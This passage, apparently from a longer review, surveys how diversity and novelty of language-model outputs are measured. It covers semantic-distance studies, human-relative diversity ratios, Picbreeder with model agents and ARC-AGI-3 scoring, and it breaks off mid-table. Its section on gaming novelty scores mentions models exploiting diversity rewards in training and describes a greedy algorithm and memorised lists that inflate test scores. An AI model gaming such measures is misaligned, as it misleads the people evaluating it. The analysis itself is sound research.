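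The best-known example in the original study is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the replies of 25 models formed two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each reply compares time to. In 2,150 of the original replies, from 43 models, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned anything to do with weaving. In 750 replies from 15 newer models, the figures were 80.5% for rivers and 13.6% for weavers. These results refute the description of two groups, but one dominant idea with many rare ones is hardly more varied.

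People might also compare time to a river, since the metaphor is among the oldest for time, but neither study has human replies for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from paid volunteers but discarded the submissions because they suspected that most came from AI.

They also tested five rewordings of the prompt on 12 topics, including one that described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies that could be classified. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but this change is small enough to be due to chance.

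### Seven models and 102 people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, supply the missing comparison with people. They gave 102 paid volunteers and 22 models three tests: the Alternative Uses Task, the Divergent Association Task, and Forward Flow, in which participants write up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. The main analysis uses seven models, each from a different developer, and counts each model as one participant.

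The table gives the average originality of individual responses and the average distance between two respondents' whole responses. Both use semantic distance.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses Task | .711 | .696 | .459 | .738 |
| Forward Flow | .603 | .637 | .534 | .835 |
| Divergent Association Task | .801 | .753 | .665 | .819 |

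The models scored slightly higher than people on two tests and slightly lower on the third, but on all three their responses were much more similar to one another than people's were. A model's answer can therefore look original when researchers score it on its own but ordinary when they compare it with another model's.

Similar phrasing could exaggerate this closeness, so Wenger and Kenett adjusted the prompt until the models' answers were about as short as people's. They also repeated the comparison using only one-word uses. The gap narrowed but did not close, with a distance of .708 between models and .850 between people. Telling the models to be as bold as possible and promising a $200 prize for the highest score raised the distance between them on the Alternative Uses Task to .576, still well below people's .738.

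The number of uses each respondent listed may also have affected the result. The analysis treated a respondent's uses for an object as one string of text, and two long lists for the same object are likely to resemble each other more than two short ones. List length can't explain the result on the Divergent Association Task, where everyone lists ten nouns. Secret use of AI by the volunteers is also unlikely to explain the gap, since it would probably have made people's answers more alike and the gap smaller.

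On the enlarged set of objects, five Llama models differed from each other about as much (.441) as the seven unrelated models did (.445). Choosing another company's model seems to have added little variety, though the tests involved only a few models from 2024 and earlier.

### Have newer models become more alike?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared three years of model releases in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, using the Hivemind requests and the Alternative Uses Task. Diversity fell significantly over time. Schaeffer and colleagues' 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were no more varied than the older ones. Replies from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805.

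Qiu and colleagues agree that individual models repeat themselves more, but they do not find that different models are converging. They followed five families of open models (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite) from 2024 to 2026 and collected at least 30 replies per model to each of 279 requests. They compared the replies on 25 measures instead of one. Replies from the same model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while replies from different models grew less alike on 14 of the 21 that did.

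Some of those 14 concern style, such as how a reply ends, but measures of content also give conflicting results. Between 2024 and 2026, the semantic distance between different models' whole replies fell by 10.0%. When a program instead matched the replies sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%. Two replies can cover the same topic but make different points, and a single vector for the whole text may obscure those differences.

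Eight people rated how similar in meaning the replies in each of 90 pairs were, and their ratings correlated more strongly with sentence matching (.61) than with whole-text similarity (.42). Patel and colleagues relied on sentence-embedding similarity, so their finding of convergence may reflect shared topics more than shared ideas. There is stronger evidence that each model repeats itself more. Neither trend has a single known cause, because the models in a family also changed in size and design from year to year.

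Qiu and colleagues tested 18 current models, including GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two replies to the same request were .101 apart if they came from one model and .176 apart if they came from different models, while random replies to any request were .895 apart. On that scale, replies from different models look almost as similar as replies from one model, although the distance between them was 74% larger. The larger models from these companies may behave differently, but they weren't tested because collecting dozens of replies per request from them was too expensive.

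### The human-relative diversity ratio

None of these 2026 comparisons says how much variety people would have shown on the same requests. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, build that comparison into the score. They start with a function K(x, y) that gives the similarity of two outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging it over pairs gives the crowding of a source, meaning how close together its outputs lie:

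- κᴴ is the average of K over pairs of answers from different people.
- κᴬ is the average of K over pairs of answers from the same model, each from a separate request.

Excess crowding is the amount by which the model exceeds people, or zero if it does not:

Δ = max(0, κᴬ − κᴴ)

The human-relative diversity ratio divides the model's diversity by people's:

ρ = (1 − κᴬ) / (1 − κᴴ)

If κᴬ equals κᴴ, then Δ is 0 and ρ is 1, which is parity. Below parity, the definitions combine into Δ = (1 − ρ)(1 − κᴴ), so ρ and Δ determine both crowding figures. For marketing slogans by GPT-5.4, ρ is .179 and Δ is .331. People's diversity, 1 − κᴴ, is therefore .331 / .821 = .403, and their crowding, κᴴ, is about .60. Adding Δ gives about .93 for the model's crowding, κᴬ.

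The main analysis defines K as (1 + cosine)/2, so the crowding of .60 for people corresponds to an average cosine of .19, and the .93 for GPT-5.4 corresponds to .85. People writing slogans for the same imaginary smartphone thus wrote lines that were only loosely related, while GPT-5.4 wrote close variants.

The human answers were 87 very short stories from Reddit, 3,047 uses that 109 people suggested for five objects, and 659 slogans by 95 people. Each model answered every prompt 50 times. The table shows ρ for an ordinary prompt and for a mixture of 32 personality descriptions. Azad and Baten made these descriptions by combining high and low levels of five traits.

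| Task | Model | Ordinary prompt | Personality mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | GPT-5.4 | .372 | .616 |
| Stories | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .486 | .699 |
| Stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash | .446 | .724 |
| Alternative uses | GPT-5.4 | .526 | .507 |
| Alternative uses | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .309 | .739 |
| Alternative uses | Gemini 2.5 Flash | .645 | .766 |
| Slogans | GPT-5.4 | .179 | .927 |
| Slogans | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .673 | .960 |
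| Slogans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | .660 | .926 |

With the ordinary prompt, the 95% intervals for all nine ratios are entirely below parity. No model is the most repetitive on every task. GPT-5.4 has by far the lowest ratio for slogans, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for alternative uses.

Personalities raised eight of the nine ratios and moved GPT-5.4's slogans from the worst result to near parity. A company could apply this by giving each chat a different personality, although the study did not check whether the slogans were still good. Raising the temperature had a similar but often weaker effect. All nine ratios were higher at the highest temperature tested than at the lowest, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5's alternative uses the gain was .14, compared with .43 from personalities.

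The comparison favours people in one respect. Each volunteer listed several slogans or uses, and the analysis drew one at random, whereas a model had to give one answer per request. People tend to start with obvious ideas, so a random item from a list is probably less common than a first thought. It would be fairer to ask the model for a list too and draw one item from it. The Reddit stories avoid this problem because each author wrote only one, and the models were still far below parity on them.

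Dividing one of Wenger and Kenett's average cosine distances by another also gives ρ, which is .62 for the Alternative Uses Task, .64 for Forward Flow and .81 for the Divergent Association Task. These ratios come from seven different models rather than one model asked repeatedly, so mixing models did not restore parity either.

### When the ratio looks close to 1

The choice of K also affects the ratio. Azad and Baten used the MuseScorer grouping system to repeat the analysis of alternative uses, setting K to 1 if two answers contained the same idea and 0 otherwise. The ratios rose to .866 for GPT-5.4, .715 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and .938 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

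These ratios look much better, but a model can still repeat itself often. With this K, crowding is the chance that two answers contain the same idea. People's diversity cannot exceed 1, so a model's crowding is at least 1 − ρ. Two answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ratio is .715, therefore contain the same idea at least 28% of the time. If two people's answers did so 2% of the time, Claude's figure would be 30%, or 15 times as high. For tasks where people rarely give the same idea, the two crowding figures are easier to interpret than the ratio.

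The grouping may also overstate the models' originality, since an extra detail in an AI answer could lead MuseScorer to put a familiar use in its own group.

Azad and Baten also estimate what repetition costs users. If X other people use the same model for the same task, a user loses this share of the value of being distinctive:

1 − e^(−XΔ)

For GPT-5.4's slogans, the loss is 28% with one other user and 96% with ten. These percentages are only illustrative, because the formula treats Δ as the chance that two outputs clash. That is reasonable when K records whether two answers contain the same idea, but for slogans Δ is a difference in average similarity. The percentages also assume that people use the model's slogan unchanged, whereas many would edit it.

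### Which human answers do models miss?

Even a ratio of exactly 1 would not show that a model produces the same range of ideas as people. Suppose 30% of people suggest using a rope as a swing, and another 1% suggest each of 70 rarer uses. A model suggests the swing and nine of the rarer uses, each 10% of the time.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two answers match | 9.7% | 10% |
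| Different uses | 71 | 10 |
| Share of people's answers that 100 new answers would match | 74% | 39% |

The ratio is .90 / .903, or almost 1, even though the model misses 61 of people's 71 uses. Average crowding squares each idea's frequency, so the 70 rare uses together add less than one percentage point to people's score. A model could even reach parity with people by giving ten uses that no person suggested.

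In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So measure the missing part directly. They divide human answers into two equal samples, and represent every answer as a point in a space of meanings. Around each answer in the first sample they draw a neighbourhood, whose radius is the typical distance from a human answer to its 15th-nearest human neighbour. Two scores follow:

- **Coverage** is the share of human answers with at least one model answer in their neighbourhood.
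- **In-boundary rate** is the share of model answers that fall in at least one human neighbourhood.

Suppose four people suggest uses for a rope, which are lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The model covers all the human answers but the belt, or three of four, and all its own answers but the lash are within the human range, or two of three.

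The second human sample shows how much coverage to expect from the same number of people. The table averages results from five open 7-to-32-billion-parameter models at a low and a high temperature.

| Task | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | .208 | .495 | .889 |
| Divergent Association Task | .220 | .552 | .894 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | .399 | .534 | .885 |

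Models were furthest behind on unusual human answers, those far from most others. Each model added to the pool helped less than the one before, and the pool stayed below the human sample despite containing more answers. Larger models had no consistent advantage, but none of the five is a leading model of 2026. Also, one set of rope uses came from a prompt that asked for several ideas at once, which discourages repetition within the batch.

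In the fan fiction, passages within a model's reach more often mentioned Harry, Hogwarts or other names from the books, and contained more dialogue. Those outside it more often had characters from outside the series and were written in fragments. Some of this difference may come from the setting, because the people wrote for a fan community while the models followed a bare request for a story of 200 to 250 words.

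A neighbourhood is only an approximate test of whether two answers share an idea. Two people and two language models judged a sample of nearest pairs, and found that both answers clearly described the same use of the rope in 77% of the covered cases and 23% of the missed ones. Widening or narrowing the neighbourhoods changed the scores considerably, but models still scored lower than people on average each time.

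Raising the temperature more than doubled coverage for the rope, while the in-boundary rate fell from .971 to .917. The extra answers outside the human range could be nonsense or uses that no one in the sample had thought of, and distance alone doesn't show which they are.

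## How can exploration be measured over time?

Researchers measure exploration by checking whether a system keeps producing things that differ from what it has produced before, or from what chance would produce. Output diversity can't show this, because it ignores order. For example, one system might invent 50 games on Monday and repeat them through Friday, while another invents ten new games each day. Both produce 50 different games that week, but only the second is still exploring on Friday.

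### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition of open-endedness. A system produces a sequence of things, which they call artifacts, and an observer tries to predict the coming ones from those already seen. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

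- **Novelty.** For every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability.** For every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition means that if the observer stops learning at any point, something harder to predict will always come later. The second means that seeing more of the history always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

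A machine that prints 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 without end fails the novelty condition. After a few rounds the observer predicts every digit correctly, and no later digit is harder to predict than the next one. A machine that prints random digits also fails. The observer can't reliably predict any digit, but the digit a million places ahead is exactly as hard to predict as the next one, so the average error never grows. A rule that rewards rarity would give a long page of random digits the highest score, because nobody else has written it. Hughes and colleagues count such noise as learnable, since the observer can keep improving an estimate of how often each digit occurs.

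The learnability condition rules out a different kind of noise. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone repeatedly switching a television to random channels, each with its own kind of static. Every switch can bring something new, but watching a hundred channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

The observer plays the same role as the norm group in a creativity test. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. The system is open-ended for an engineering student, who would find the designs both new and instructive. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which would find the designs new but could learn nothing from them, or for an alien with far greater knowledge of aircraft, who would understand the designs but find nothing new in them.

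A system may not stay open-ended for long. AdA, an AI agent that trains on tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept gaining abilities that would surprise a human observer, but its novelty levelled off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of one month. The observer's memory is also a limit. Someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles will eventually forget what a derivative is, which makes the article on the chain rule harder to follow instead of easier.

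### A random walk passes

To apply the definition, a researcher could train a predictor on the first part of a system's record, test it on later parts, and repeat this with longer and longer first parts. In an open-ended system, each predictor's errors grow as it is tested on later parts, but the errors on any given part shrink as the predictor is trained on more of the record before it.

The next table does both, but it describes a person who tosses a coin at every step and moves one metre left or right. The best prediction of the walker's position is where the observer last saw them, and the average squared error, in square metres, equals the number of steps since then.

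| Steps seen | Error at step 40 | Error at step 50 | Error at step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

By this measure an aimless walk is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide which features are worth predicting, so an observer who doesn't care where the walker is could choose another measure of error. That is reasonable, but it makes the result depend heavily on the observer's choice. The definition also doesn't address whether the changes are useful. Two older methods from research on simulated evolution deal with parts of this problem, one by keeping an archive and the other by simulating chance.

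### Archives of past behaviour

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008. Their best-known experiment evolves controllers for simulated robots in a maze. The usual method scores each robot by how close it gets to the exit and breeds from the best. In a maze with dead ends near the exit, this leads the whole population into a dead end, because the correct route first goes away from the exit.

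Novelty search ignores the exit. It describes each robot's behaviour by the place where the robot ends up, and compares that place with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours nearest to x. If k is 3 and the nearest three robots stopped 2, 3 and 7 metres away, the novelty is 4. The program breeds from the robots with the highest novelty and adds sufficiently novel ones to the archive. Without an archive, the population could drift from one corner to another and back, and each return would look new.

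In the harder of Lehman and Stanley's two mazes, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while a search that rewarded closeness to the exit found it in 3. But when they opened up the outer wall, robots could score as novel by wandering further into empty space, and they rarely reached the exit. An archive of past behaviours can establish that a behaviour is new to the system, but endlessly reaching new positions is no better than a random walk.

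### Shadow runs

In 1992, the philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard proposed evolutionary activity statistics to test whether simulated evolution produces useful novelty or mere change. Each new genetic variant gets a counter that goes up by one for every time step the variant remains present. A useful variant tends to survive, so its counter gets high.

Chance alone can keep a population changing forever, because variants with no advantage can survive by luck. Suppose 1,000 organisms all reproduce equally well, and one birth in 100 carries a new mutation. Each generation then brings ten new variants, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance that its descendants eventually take over the population. A variant that will take over therefore appears about once every 100 generations. A list of these variants would keep growing even though none was better than what it replaced.

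Bedau, Packard and their colleagues therefore added a neutral shadow, a second simulation that runs beside the first. Whenever an organism is born or dies in the real run, one is born or dies in the shadow too, and mutations occur at the same rate. But the shadow picks at random which organism reproduces or dies, so traits have no effect on success. If variants in the shadow almost never reach a count of 200, a variant in the real run that reaches 500 probably survived because of its traits.

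The shadow is a reference population that changes only by chance, and comparing a system with it reveals what an archive misses. The comparison would also identify a walker that chooses its steps by tossing a coin, because its walk looks the same as its shadow's.

In 1998, Bedau, Emile Snyder and Packard used the method to sort evolving systems into those with no adaptive activity, those with a limited amount and those in which it keeps growing. Unlike the artificial worlds they tested, the fossil record appeared to belong to the last group. The comparison was uneven, because nobody can run a shadow of life on Earth. A shadow also drifts away from the real run until the two populations have little in common. To limit this drift, Alastair Channon repeatedly reset the shadow to match the real population, and he reported in 2001 that a simulation called Geb showed unbounded activity.

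### Do later ideas get better?

Listing uses for a brick is a small-scale form of exploration. Guilford and two colleagues reported in 1957 that later ideas tend to be more unusual than earlier ones, which psychologists call the serial order effect. A common explanation is that people first recall familiar uses and then have to search more widely. Roger Beaty and Paul Silvia reported in 2012 that the effect is weaker in people with higher fluid intelligence, who start with more creative ideas. This suggests that deliberate control of the search matters as well as the order in which memories surface.

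Part of the effect follows from not repeating oneself and requires no search. Suppose a person has one favourite idea, which makes up 50% of everyone's first answers, and 50 others that make up 1% each. The person draws ideas at random without repeating any. The favourite then comes first 50% of the time, second 25% of the time and third 13% of the time. Under the 1 − f rule, with f taken from first answers, average originality rises from .75 for the first idea to .87 for the second and .93 for the third, even though the person's thinking has not changed. This calculation works like a shadow run for lists, and only a steeper rise than it predicts would be evidence that people search differently as they go on.

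Domanti and colleagues cite studies in which language models' later answers were also more novel than their earlier ones. The same calculation applies to models, since a model writing a list has its earlier items in its input and usually avoids repeating them. A model may also put obvious uses first because people do so in the lists they write.

The effect can only occur within a single chat. A thousand separate chats produce only first ideas, which helps explain why repeated samples are so alike.

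### Picbreeder without people

Picbreeder, a website online from 2008 until about 2016, is a favourite example of open-ended discovery by people. Its users bred pictures, each produced by a small neural network that turned the position of each point into a colour. The site showed the user a group of pictures, the user picked one or more, and the site made mutated offspring for the user to pick from again. Anyone could continue from a picture that somebody else had published. The surviving records cover 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry.

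*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt version of the system in which vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, replaced the users. Most runs used Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the start of each session, the model saw 100 pictures from the shared archive and either chose one to continue from or started afresh. It then chose parents from 15 pictures at a time for 20 generations, published one picture and gave it a title. The researchers set no goal. They had first let the models decide when to publish, but the models published quickly and stopped, so the researchers fixed the session length at slightly below the human average.

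Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated each condition six times. They compared the archives on four measures:

- **Semantic recall** is how well the archive depicts 1,824 common objects. For each object's name, a program finds the picture that fits it best.
- **Visual coverage** is how widely the pictures spread in a numerical model of appearance. A program picks 100 pictures that are far apart and finds the smallest radius at which circles around them enclose all the others.
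- **Semantic coverage** is the same radius for one-sentence captions of the pictures, which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes.
- **Tree balance** is how evenly the family tree branches. It is low when most pictures descend from a few favourites.

| Who made the choices | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | .089 | .681 | .730 | .363 |
| Model, default setting | .087 | .614 | .696 | .235 |
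| Model, with random choices a quarter of the time | .088 | .638 | .717 | .249 |
| Model, with 1,000 personalities | .088 | .665 | .734 | .476 |
| Chance alone | .080 | .612 | .692 | .540 |

The last row works like a shadow run, because mutation continues but nobody's taste influences the result. Against that baseline, the default model's choices made the pictures more recognisable but hardly more varied. The model's visual coverage was .002 above chance, compared with .069 for people. It often published dozens of slight variations on one form, such as a fox or a fishbone.

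Giving the agents personalities helped most. Another language model wrote 1,000 character traits, and each session began with one of them. Visual coverage then rose until its lead over chance was about three-quarters of the human lead. With only ten traits, coverage didn't rise at all, and one agent, whose trait was a search for the colour of terracotta, filled part of an archive with near-identical reddish squares.

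With 1,000 personalities, semantic coverage exceeded the human figure by less than the standard error. This is not good evidence of parity. Between 10 and 20% of the pictures in the runs with many personalities were noisy patterns, mostly grey, that depict nothing recognisable. Earle and colleagues suspect that these pictures work like images designed to fool a model. Since the same model chose the pictures and wrote the captions, the measure may partly reflect the model's mistakes.

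Giving the model more memory did not reliably increase its visual coverage. A model that saw only the current 15 pictures kept publishing duplicates, and its coverage (.527) was well below chance. Showing it one earlier step raised coverage to .614, but showing it ten lowered coverage to .512, and several of those archives filled with soda cans seen from above. Coverage recovered to .595 with the full history of the session, but those runs also asked the model to explain how its picture was new, so the history may not have caused the recovery. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse than 2.5 Pro and concentrated even more on perfecting a few forms.

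Earle and colleagues judge that people also produced sharper pictures and made bigger changes from one picture to the next. In one human lineage, a face became an eye, then a frog, then a car. A model reached a similar car through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. The researchers based these judgments on their own impressions of selected examples, and they suggest user studies as a next step.

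The human figures also come from a single archive, Picbreeder, so nobody knows how much a second group of users would have differed from the first. Its users were probably more enthusiastic than most people, and there were likely thousands of them, whereas every model run used copies of one model.

### Scoring exploration by human moves

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, measures goal-directed exploration. It consists of 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the actions do, what counts as winning, and how to win each level.

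The games also had to be new. According to the Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers checked whether one program could solve two games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This is a novelty score that uses earlier games as its reference and program length instead of semantic distance.

To get a human standard, the Foundation had about ten members of the public try each game in person, once only. For each level, it ranks the people who completed the level by the number of actions they took and uses the middle person's count, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. If that count is h and the AI system needs a actions, the score for the level is

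S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

*VISTA* (2026) reports that the official scoring program uses this formula. (The technical report prints the square outside the limit, which would allow scores up to 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.) If the middle person needed 20 actions, a system that also needs 20 scores 100%, one that needs 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 4%. Only actions in the game count, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

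Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. A game's total also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so speed on the early levels doesn't make up for missing the last one. To save money, the Foundation stops a system that has used five times the human count on a level. It considers the loss negligible, since finishing that late would earn at most 4%. But players must complete the levels in order, so a system stopped on the second level also loses its chance at the later levels, which are worth more.

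The score also depends on which person is used as the reference. The first version used the second-best person. If five people needed 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 actions, a system that needed 40 would score 56% against the second-best person and 100% against the median. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old standard depended too much on luck, because one lucky early move could produce an action count that nobody could match by reasoning. Replacing that standard and raising the limit per level together increased scores by about half a percentage point.

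A system that scores 100% keeps pace with the median successful player on every level of every game, which is better than a typical person does. People who got stuck on a level are left out of that level's action count. The Foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people completed each one. In the 25 public games, people completed all the levels in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). They completed one game in 10 of 10 attempts and another in only 2 of 12.

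### From half a per cent to 100%

AI systems went from almost complete failure to that standard in eight months. The table shows verified scores on the Foundation's private games. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
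|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The July figure is from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the December figures are from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and used them to plan.

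Memory largely explains the gap between the last two columns. In July, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping GPT-5.6's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its scores. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A player who forgets which button opened the door has to spend actions finding out again. More history helped here, but in Picbreeder it often led the model to repeat itself, perhaps because a game has rules to discover, while Picbreeder's users had only their own preferences to follow.

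The methods of exploration also changed. The two best entries in a 2025 trial competition tried as many different actions as they could to find a win by chance. The winner, which learned to predict which actions would change the picture, scored 12.58%. The system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 75.56% on the 2026 competition's public leaderboard, running offline on a single graphics card. It tests a guess about the rules with a few actions, then records what it has confirmed or ruled out. It has no separately trained strategy for exploring.

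### Why efficient search is not open-ended

These results show that current models can explore an unfamiliar game efficiently, but efficient exploration is nearly the opposite of what novelty search rewards. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that every exploratory action counts against the ARC-AGI-3 score, and that the penalty is quadratic. Suppose two systems can both win a level in 20 actions, the human baseline. One does so and scores 100%. The other first spends 20 actions trying out a strange machine that turns out to be irrelevant to winning, so it finishes in 40 actions and scores 25%. Novelty search would reward the second system more if the machine did something that no earlier player had made it do.

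The goal also ends the exploration, because the designers decide in advance what counts as winning and a perfect player stops once it wins. By Hughes and colleagues' definition, a game offers no more novelty once the observer has fully worked out its rules. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%, which leaves almost nothing for a better explorer to gain, but a measure of open-endedness should always leave room for improvement.

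Picbreeder shows how a fixed goal can hinder exploration. Earle and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers set pictures that users had discovered as targets for an evolutionary program. The program failed to reach them by simply selecting for resemblance. The people who bred the car had not set out to make one, and a program that scored every picture by its likeness to a car would probably have discarded the frog.

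Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of the discovery of existing rules. Counting actions will be less useful on those tasks unless the designers already know what the player is supposed to invent.

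## How can a novelty score be gamed?

A novelty score can rise without the ideas becoming newer. Sometimes this happens by accident, for example when one study asks for creative answers and another doesn't. A developer can also tune a system to a known test, or use the score as a reward in training, so that the system learns whatever raises it. Models have exploited diversity rewards in several training experiments, but evidence is lacking that developers have tuned released models to novelty tests.

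The underlying problem is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Suppose an answer's score is its true novelty plus an unrelated error, and both follow a normal curve. If someone picks an answer because it scores s points above average, its true novelty is on average only this far above the mean:

s × V / (V + W)

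Here V is the variance of true novelty and W is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, half of the chosen answer's lead is error. Training can do more damage than choosing among existing answers, because it changes the answers and may produce errors that never occurred when researchers first checked the score.

### Instructions and coaching

People score higher when a tester tells them to be creative. In 1975, the psychologist David Harrington asked students to list uses for common objects and explicitly told some of them to "be creative". Those students listed more creative uses, and their scores were more closely related to personality traits associated with creativity, so the gain was not a form of cheating. But it is misleading when a study gives the instruction to only one side of a comparison.

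Coaching also raises scores. In 2004, Scott, Leritz and Mumford reviewed 70 studies of creativity training and found average gains of about three-quarters of a standard deviation on divergent thinking, but only about a third of one on creative performance. Many courses have students practise the kind of exercise the tests use, which may explain part of the difference.

A coach can also hand out answers. Suppose 30 pupils learn that brick dust makes red paint, and all of them write this in a test. None of them gets a point if answers must be unique within the class, but all 30 do if answers are scored against a fixed list of common ones, like Torrance's, and red paint isn't on the list.

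Language models respond to instructions even more strongly. When Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen asked for a creature as different as possible from any on Earth, every model in AlienBench scored at least 8.68 out of 10. Ministral 3 fell from first place under the plain prompt to ninth, DeepSeek rose from eighth to first, and the rank correlation between the two prompts was −.13.

Both prompts are reasonable tests. The plain one shows what a model does by default, and the request for maximal difference shows how far it can go. But people answered only the plain prompt, so nobody knows how they would have done on the other, which alone accounts for 45% of GPT-6 Luna's overall AlienBench score.

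Answers can each score higher on novelty without becoming more varied as a group. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 81 design problems, such as buying a train ticket online, using 25 prompts. Two prompts were plain requests for ideas. The others followed methods such as brainstorming or steered the model away from obvious kinds of idea. Simple prompting strategies raised originality, but different models' ideas stayed alike. The study measured novelty as distance from the ideas that models gave in response to the plain prompts, so a prompt that pushes every model in the same new direction can raise all their scores even if their ideas remain similar to one another.

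A developer who tried 25 equally good prompts and reported only the best result would also gain about two standard errors by luck alone.

### A program that beats the word test

The Divergent Association Task has an especially simple exploit. Schapiro and colleagues describe a greedy algorithm, meaning a program that makes the best available choice at each step without planning ahead:

1. Pick a random noun from a list of about 42,000.
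2. For every other noun, calculate its average cosine similarity to the words chosen so far.
3. Add the noun with the lowest average, and repeat until there are ten words.

Suppose the program has chosen "violin" and "gravel". "Trumpet" might have a similarity of .60 to the first and .04 to the second, which averages .32. "Mud" might average .30 and "treaty" .03, so the program adds "treaty".

Over 120 runs, the program's lists averaged 94.1, more than four standard deviations above the language models' average of 81.1. People averaged 78.4, but that figure uses one model of word meaning while the other two average results from three, so the gap with people is approximate. The program scores well because it searches directly for what the test measures, even though it can't write a sentence.

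A memorised list works almost as well. Anybody who copies Olson and colleagues' 95-point list, which begins with hippo and jumper, will get the same score. Some models seem to repeat a single list. Mistral 7B's lists averaged 81.2 points, and their scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, compared with 6.4 for people.

But repetition doesn't prove that the list came from the training data. The model might have learned something like the greedy algorithm, or it might have a general ability to connect distant ideas. Schapiro and colleagues expect only that general ability to help with creative work. Researchers might distinguish these possibilities by studying a model's internal calculations, but nobody has yet done this for these scores.

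Rare uses for a brick are just as easy to memorise. A developer could train a model on 20 uses that nobody in a sample of 200 people gave, and the model would get full marks for rarity every time it repeated one. AlienBench has the same weakness, since a model could reuse one strange creature under a new name. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen warn that developers might tune models to their benchmark, but they report no case of it.

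### Nonsense and rewording

Most novelty measures give high scores to nonsense, and a few garbled answers can go unnoticed in an average that looks normal. Carichon and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. The median for Llama 3.1 70B was 70, but the mean was 1,803, so most of its output was coherent and a small part was extremely odd. They think this probably had little effect on their novelty averages, because cosine distances have an upper limit. That is reasonable for an average over all ideas, but they also report scores for the top five ideas, where an outlier counts for more.

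Rewording is harder to spot because the text still makes sense. A program that groups answers should put a paraphrase in the same group as the original. *GENIE* also ran its edited and reworded stories through other measures. The table shows how many standard deviations each measure's novelty score rose.

| Measure | New plot | New setting | New perspective | Rewording only |
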